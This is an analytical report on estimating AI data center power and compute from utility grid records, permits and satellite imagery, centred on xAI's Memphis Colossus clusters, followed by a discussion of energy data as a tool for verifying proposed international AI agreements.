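In the autumn of 2024, the grid could supply between a third and a half of what the cluster needed. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines.

By the time the first connection was complete, xAI had doubled the cluster, so grid power again fell short of the site's needs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported that the site had 200,000 chips when the substation came online. The 150 megawatts xAI had requested for the first 100,000 chips now covered 50% to 75% of the campus's needs.

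By August 2024, MLGW had published the owner's name, the building, the megawatts requested and the upgrades required. None of the Virginia substations has a public record that complete. But someone who followed only the grid record would have misjudged the timing, because a connection that still needed a board vote and a new substation looked like a plan for 2025. Since 50 megawatts would run at most 33,000 to 50,000 H100s, that reader would have missed at least half of what was then, according to Nvidia, the world's largest AI supercomputer.

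An inspector with access to MLGW's meters would have done only slightly better. A steady load of up to 50 megawatts is well above the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten say a utility can notice, so the inspector would have noticed the site but underestimated its size. The meters could also mislead an inspector on hot days, because xAI has agreed to take less from the grid when demand is high and has 150 megawatts of batteries as well as the turbines. A sudden drop at the meter might mean only that xAI had switched to its own power.

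### The second 150 megawatts

In May 2025, MLGW expected to deliver the second 150 megawatts by December. It had finished its study, and a second substation was under construction. WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports that TVA's board didn't authorize the power until February 11, 2026. The site was reported to have 200,000 chips nine months before that vote.

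Most of the power had apparently still not arrived that August. MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined, according to a Memphis Commercial Appeal report cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Alternatively, the connection may have been ready, but xAI wasn't using all of it.

TVA's own announcements would have been little help in following any of this.

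| Board meeting | How TVA described the approval | Size, from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2024 | A "greater than 100-megawatt firm power arrangement" | 150 MW |
| February 11, 2026 | "Load Greater than 100 MWs" | Up to 150 MW more |
| August 20, 2026 | "Load Greater than 100 megawatts" | Not disclosed |

The wording comes from the meeting recap by TVA (2024), the agenda in TVA's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026) and a press release by TVA (2026). TVA names no customer or place in any of the three. "Greater than 100" repeats the threshold for a board vote, so it could describe a load of 101 megawatts or 1,000. TVA does identify the 2024 customer in its list of approved resolutions, as "CTC Property LLC (xAI)". It posts resolutions within a week of each meeting, so a reader could have found the name there by mid-November 2024, but by then local newspapers had been covering the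 project for five months.

### Colossus 2

xAI bought the site for its second cluster in March 2025, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that has threatened to sue the company. The building is at 5420 Tulane Road in Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border.

MLGW's May 2025 update describes the only early grid requests for the site. xAI first asked for 260 megawatts, a request MLGW didn't study. They then discussed a range from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts, and MLGW was waiting for a final request. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), which is almost identical, leaves out both the first request and the range.

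By that summer, xAI seemed to have given up on getting much power from MLGW. On July 22, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying about half a megawatt to the building under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering Colossus 2. Half a megawatt is enough for about 125 homes by ERCOT's estimate. In August, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said that the utility would provide no more than a small amount and that TVA might not provide much either (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*).

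xAI had bought a former power plant site about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, and the town's mayor expected it to supply the Memphis data center, according to Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* later counted 69 temporary gas turbines there. The Memphis utility's records captured very little of the data center or its power supply because the two were in different states.

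On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world." MLGW's latest published figure for grid supply at the address was half a megawatt, from six months earlier, so an estimate based on it would have missed nearly the whole cluster.

Musk may have been describing the size the site was growing toward, as he seems to have done in July 2024. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the best independent estimate, from Epoch AI, which put the computing equipment across the Memphis sites at 1.29 gigawatts, with 670,000 chips. If the first cluster accounts for 200 to 300 megawatts, Colossus 2 had about a gigawatt by September. In August, MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts, which would cover about 12% of the combined computing load, not counting cooling.

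The informal range in MLGW's May 2025 update turned out to be the best clue to the size of Colossus 2 in any grid record. Its upper end, 1.1 gigawatts, is close to the later estimate, while the 260 megawatts that xAI first requested is about a quarter of that estimate. But nobody could have known in 2025 which end of the range to believe, especially after McGowen said that xAI would take hardly any power.

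#### A larger connection in 2026

The load that TVA's board approved on August 20, 2026, was for MZX Tech, a SpaceXAI affiliate, according to the Commercial Appeal. MZX Tech will buy directly from TVA, so this power may never appear in MLGW's totals. SpaceXAI will also build the necessary lines and transformers itself, so TVA may have no construction project of its own to publish, unlike Dominion, which describes each new substation at a public meeting.

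On November 29, Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts, which would add almost a gigawatt. Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA confirming the figure, the voltage or a date. It contrasted Musk's figure with the approval of "more than 100 megawatts," but the two may not conflict, since TVA's phrase sets no upper limit. If Musk's figure is right, a grid connection roughly as large as the cluster will arrive more than ten months after he declared the cluster operational.

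These requests are hard to divide between the two states. The 260 megawatts was for Tulane Road in Tennessee. MZX Tech owns that land, but it also owns the Southaven power plant and another 104 acres in Mississippi, and TVA hasn't disclosed the terms of the agreement. The Mississippi records mostly concern turbines and buildings. On September 1, Southaven approved plans for a data center of about 660,000 square feet across the road from the power plant (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). A data center there might not need power from a utility to open.

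The company using a data center can also change without a new grid request. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, which competes with Grok, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. A utility would have no reason to record whether a given megawatt served xAI's models or Anthropic's.

### Is Memphis an exception?

The Memphis project is clearly unusual in some ways. xAI found an empty factory that already had a substation and a 16-inch gas main, and filled it with chips in about four months. A developer building on an empty field usually needs two to three years, which gives the utility time to prepare the grid connection. xAI also accepted legal and political trouble that other companies might avoid. It has agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, and the dispute may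 make other states less willing to allow so many turbines.

But the utility was unusually quick, so the gap was shorter than it would be in most places. MLGW had the first 150 megawatts in service within about a year of the project's announcement. At Slayden Creek in Virginia, Dominion expects first power to come nearly six years after the need meeting. A developer there with turbines and a finished building could run for years before the grid connection opened. The Hornbaker customer, also in Virginia, may have to decide whether to start on turbines too, since its forecast demand begins about two years before its station is due to open.

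Other very large AI campuses are also planning their own generation, but not always in the same order. The Abilene campus combines a grid connection with gas generators. Near Piketon, SB Energy plans enough gas generation for the whole campus, but the first phase will run on the existing grid. The early grid request near Piketon was a good guide to the first phase, while the one in Memphis lagged behind the cluster from the start. At both sites, the first request was for a small fraction of the eventual power.

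FERC, ERCOT and the consultancy working on PJM's forecast already make some allowance for data centers with their own power plants. Long waits for grid connections are one of the main reasons developers consider generating their own power.

These records can't show what share of planned AI capacity will start this way, because a campus enters a utility's queue only when it applies for a connection, which may be after it is already running or never. Speculative projects make the queue's total too high, sites like Colossus 2 make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

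SpaceX is seeking the TVA connection for a cluster that already runs without one, which suggests that it doesn't regard its own generators as a permanent substitute for the grid. It has also offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for Colossus 3, a 6-gigawatt campus planned in Cochise County, Arizona. The utility there may therefore have a much fuller record of the project than MLGW had of Colossus 2.

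## What a megawatt figure says about chips and training runs

In Memphis, outsiders could compare the grid's megawatt figure with an announced number of chips. At most sites the megawatt figure is available first, and outsiders have to estimate the computing capacity from it. The arithmetic is simple, but several of the inputs are uncertain.

### From site power to computation

Two formulas are enough to convert a megawatt figure into a number of chips and the total computation those chips can do in a given time.

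N = P / (k × w)

C = N × s × u × t

The table applies them to an 800-megawatt site, the size of the first phase near Piketon, with round numbers for the other inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Power the site can draw | 800 million watts |
| k | Overhead: the site's power divided by the power of its AI servers | 1.2 |
| w | Power per chip, including its share of the server | 2,000 watts |
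| N | Number of chips | About 333,000 |
| s | Peak speed of one chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| u | Share of peak speed that the chips achieve | 35% |
| t | Length of the run | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds |
| C | Total computation | About 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations |

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chips never sustain their peak speed in training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

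### Replacing the round numbers

Epoch AI divides overhead into two parts in its database of AI data centers. Networking and other computing equipment adds 14% to the power of the AI servers. Cooling and electrical losses then add another 20% at sites run by big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40% elsewhere. Together, these make k about 1.37 at the big cloud companies' sites and 1.60 elsewhere, not 1.2.

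Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power and speed of several common chips. The power per chip in the table below already includes the 14%. The lower end of each range assumes 40% for cooling and losses, and the higher end assumes 20%. The table uses the same 35% and 90 days as before.

| Chip | Power per chip | Peak speed, operations per second | Chips at 800 MW | Operations in 90 days |
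|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 393,000 to 459,000 | 2.1 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 656,000 to 765,000 | 2.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 273,000 to 319,000 | 3.7 to 4.3 × 10²⁷ |

The round numbers are a good approximation for the GB200 because the higher overhead roughly cancels out its lower server power of 1,833 watts. For an H100 site, they would overstate the computation by about 80% or more. If the chip is unknown, the same 800 megawatts could support between 2.1 × 10²⁷ and 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

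The number of chips is an even worse guide to computing capacity than power is. A Trainium2 site would have more than twice as many chips as a GB200 site but do about 40% less computing. Nvidia's product names also make chip counts ambiguous. A GB200 is strictly a package of two processors, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 processors. The table also counts processors, so a reader who took each GB200 to be a two-processor package would double the actual number.

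When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips begin operating about three months after they are sold. The resulting estimates still span a wide range. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI's figure may cover only the computing equipment or may also include cooling.

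A new request is harder to convert, because the site will probably use chips that aren't on sale yet. Three rough estimates of how fast chips are improving are available:

- The GB200 does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as the H100, which came out roughly two years earlier. That is about 1.3 times a year.
- Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center doubles every ten months and the record for computing every seven. The difference implies about 1.4 times a year.
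- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a figure of about 1.6 times a year.

The GB200 went on sale around the end of 2024. With three more years of progress at these rates, an 800-megawatt site opening in early 2028 could do between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. That is at least four times as many as the same site could do with H100s, and the grid request would be identical.

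The 35% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The peak speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use. A run in 16-bit arithmetic would have about half the peak speed.

For estimating how many chips the site could hold when finished, the full 800 megawatts requested is a better input than the 560 left after applying PJM's 70% utilization rate. The formula uses the chips' rated power, and one reason a site draws less than it requested is that chips rarely draw their full rated power. Applying the 70% could therefore leave out chips that are there. For any earlier date, the ramp schedule is the better input.

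### Years of waiting for a run of weeks

The result is an upper limit on the computation the site could do if every chip worked on one job for 90 days. It isn't evidence that anyone will run such a job.

Timing is one reason. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The grid request often comes before construction starts. For the site near Piketon, AEP presented the request in February 2026 for power that OpenAI expects to use in 2028. A company could complete about eight 90-day training runs elsewhere in that time. The site would reach full load even later, since OpenAI describes a six-year buildout. The 20-year lease is long enough for about 80 such runs, and the utility wouldn't receive a new application for any of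 them.

Plans also change during the wait. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. The tenant can change even after a site opens. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Google as well as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. These deals came too late to appear in a request filed in 2024 or 2025.

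Anthropic is also planning data centers of its own, under a program called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land, secure the power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them for five years. A utility's records for these sites will presumably list a partner's name.

### Training, experiments and inference

An unidentified AI data center may have nothing to do with the companies that train the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to tasks such as choosing which advertisements to show people. The leading developers' share has probably grown in 2026.

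Even at those companies, a large part of the computing serves users. Reported spending gives the best picture of the split.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About $4.1 billion (60%) | About $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

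The figures for OpenAI come from three Epoch AI analyses, which cover its research spending, its total bill and the users of AI chips. Epoch AI also broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending, using reports in The Information. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The two companies seem to be moving in opposite directions, so there is no standard ratio to apply to a campus. A site that OpenAI rents might be split evenly, while one that Anthropic rents might be used mostly for research. The ratios are also company-wide averages, and a company could use one campus entirely for training and another entirely for serving customers.

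"Research and training" includes experiments, unreleased models and other research as well as the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that those final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

For OpenAI, 9.6% of $5 billion is $480 million, or about 7% of its total computing spending that year. If an 800-megawatt campus divided its work the same way, final training runs would use an average of 56 megawatts. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measured dollars rather than operations, and final runs may use the chips more or less efficiently than experiments do. An inspector would also care about very large experiments, so 7% is probably too low an estimate of the share of computing that matters for safety.

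The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data centers, lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as parts of training. In both, a model spends much of its time producing text, which is the same kind of computing as answering users.

Companies can move work between sites without telling a utility. Anthropic has built software that assigns its jobs to different types of chips at different cloud providers, according to Forlini. A company could therefore use a campus to train a model in March and to answer customers' questions in April, on the same grid connection.

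#### Whether a meter could show the difference

A large training run can produce a recognizable pattern at the meter because thousands of chips start and stop together. Scher and Thiergart note that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the data center's power consumption jumped or fell almost instantly by tens of megawatts. Power use should be smoother during inference, since requests arrive at different times.

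An operator could probably hide the power swings of a large synchronized job easily, for example by adding servers to the job gradually. Microsoft already smooths its load because sudden swings can destabilize the grid. It describes three methods: giving chips extra work during lulls, making them limit their own power, and using on-site energy storage. So although large swings would be reasonable evidence of one big synchronized job, a smooth load would be very weak evidence against one.

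### One run at several campuses

A ceiling on a training run can also be too low if it is calculated for one site, because a run can use several. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber-optic cables and plans to add more sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" and says the sites will finish training jobs in weeks instead of several months.

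During a training run, each chip works on a slice of the training data, then shares its results with all the others to update the model together. A slow connection would delay the whole network, so distance between chips is a disadvantage. Microsoft accepts it because land and power are hard to find in one place. Mark Russinovich, Azure's technology chief, says training now needs the infrastructure of several data centers.

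Two linked 800-megawatt sites with GB200s could do up to 8.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, minus whatever they lost to the slower connection between them. Their grid requests would go to different utilities, and neither utility would have a reason to record the fiber link. Someone searching PJM's or ERCOT's records for one very large campus could miss a training run split across three ordinary-looking ones.

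The network doesn't prove that Microsoft always uses the sites this way, because the company also designed them to handle inference and to shift work between them as demand changes.

### How Epoch AI combines the evidence

Grid requests describe what a developer plans to build, so an outsider needs other sources to find out what it has built. Epoch AI had combined such sources for 86 sites by September 2026.

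Satellite images are the best evidence of progress. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution images to see when a developer clears land and roofs the buildings, then buys sharper ones to look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Many warehouses and factories have one of these, but few have all three. Drone video and thermal images sometimes show whether a building has started operating.

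The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power, because almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from a model based on hundreds of products. They then use two formulas:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

site power = computing power × peak overhead for cooling and losses

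At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using their model, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment doesn't always work well. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove more heat, and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI can't use the method at all on Amazon's standard data centers, because they have no obvious fans outside.

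Permits help correct such errors. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators. The permit lists their number and size, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. For example, Microsoft chose the location of its Atlanta data center for the reliable grid power and left out on-site generation for the AI chips, so an estimate based on generators would be far below the site's peak power.

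Epoch AI gives several error ranges for its estimates of computing power:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Range of cooling capacity that product specifications allow | Up to twice or half the estimate |
| Cases with another estimate for comparison | Cooling model gives 77% to 118% of the other figure |
| All estimates of a site's computing power | Within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time |

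If an estimate is 800 megawatts, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true figure is between 571 and 1,120 megawatts. That is precise enough to tell a very large campus from an ordinary data center, but much less precise than a utility's own figure for a connection. The ranges cover only uncertainty about power, and uncertainty about the chips adds to it.

Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model partly to fit the comparison cases, so the 77% to 118% range makes its estimates look somewhat more accurate than they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Outsiders can therefore check Epoch AI's arithmetic more easily than its identification of equipment, which caused the mistake in Wisconsin.

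An interconnection request can reveal a planned data center before anyone has cleared the land. A satellite image taken a year or two later can show whether the developer went ahead, but neither source reliably identifies who uses the site.

### Energy data in proposals for AI agreements

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or ban the most dangerous AI development and asked how countries could check each other's compliance. Energy data has three main uses in these proposals.

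To find undeclared data centers, Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring power grids and off-grid generation, and keeping a registry of data centers that use more than 1 megawatt, including those without AI chips. Power accounting can also help check what operators declare. If an operator declares 100,000 H100s, the site should draw no more than about 174 to 203 megawatts by Epoch AI's figures, so a reading of 300 megawatts would suggest undeclared equipment. Energy data could also confirm a shutdown, since chips can't train anything without power.

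#### The case for using it

Data centers can't easily do without power, and PJM already collects the site, owner, size and schedule of every large project on a form. A government could use these records to start a list of places to inspect. If it learned of a campus two years before opening, it could negotiate access, install cameras during construction or check the building for hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends similar checks of a data center's design, modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

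On this view, a grid record only has to make the search manageable. It can't distinguish training from inference, but inspectors would determine that on site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspecting that many would be expensive but possible.

If a site's grid connection and on-site generators can supply only 20 megawatts in total, the site can't host a training run that needs 200, whatever its operator claims or conceals. Energy data is much better for ruling out a large run at a known site than for showing that one is happening.

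#### Limits that a small site could break

How well this works depends on the limit in the agreement. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The formulas above give the power a site would need to reach each limit in 90 days, at 35% of peak speed and with 20% for cooling and losses.

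| Limit | Power needed with GB200s | Power needed with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 184 MW | 324 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1.8 MW | 3.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.18 MW | 0.32 MW |

A site that could exceed the highest limit this quickly would appear in every large-load process described so far. Sites that could exceed the other two limits that quickly would be below even New York's 10-megawatt threshold. A 0.1-megawatt data center uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States has millions. An 800-megawatt campus with GB200s would exceed the lowest limit in about half an hour.

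Better chips and training methods will keep reducing the power that a dangerous training run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as this happens, finding hidden data centers would be the first part of an agreement to stop working.

#### Other objections

The list of sites would include many false leads, such as ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. If inspectors worked from interconnection requests, they would also have to sort through projects that nobody will build. A list based on signed contracts or finished substations would be shorter, but it would give less warning.

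A government that wanted to hide a data center could also tell its utilities not to cooperate, or power the site with its own generators. SpaceX openly ran much of its Memphis computing on gas turbines. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could secretly generate substantial power.

Power accounting can miss a chip upgrade, because an operator that replaced its H100s with GB200s could do about 76% more computing at the same power. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the method is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and other computers.

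For these reasons, they advise governments to track the chips rather than search for data centers. That is probably the right first priority, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, while almost any country can supply 10 megawatts to a building. But chip tracking wouldn't account for every chip already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner. If those were all H100s in one place, they would need roughly 1.7 gigawatts, which would be extremely hard to hide. The missing chips are therefore probably not all in one place, though energy data can't show where they are.

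Baker and colleagues warn that inspections become harder as developers get better at spreading training over many small clusters. Ten linked 18-megawatt sites, each too small to count as a large load in Texas, could together reach 10²⁷ operations in about 90 days if they all used GB200s and the connections between them were fast enough.
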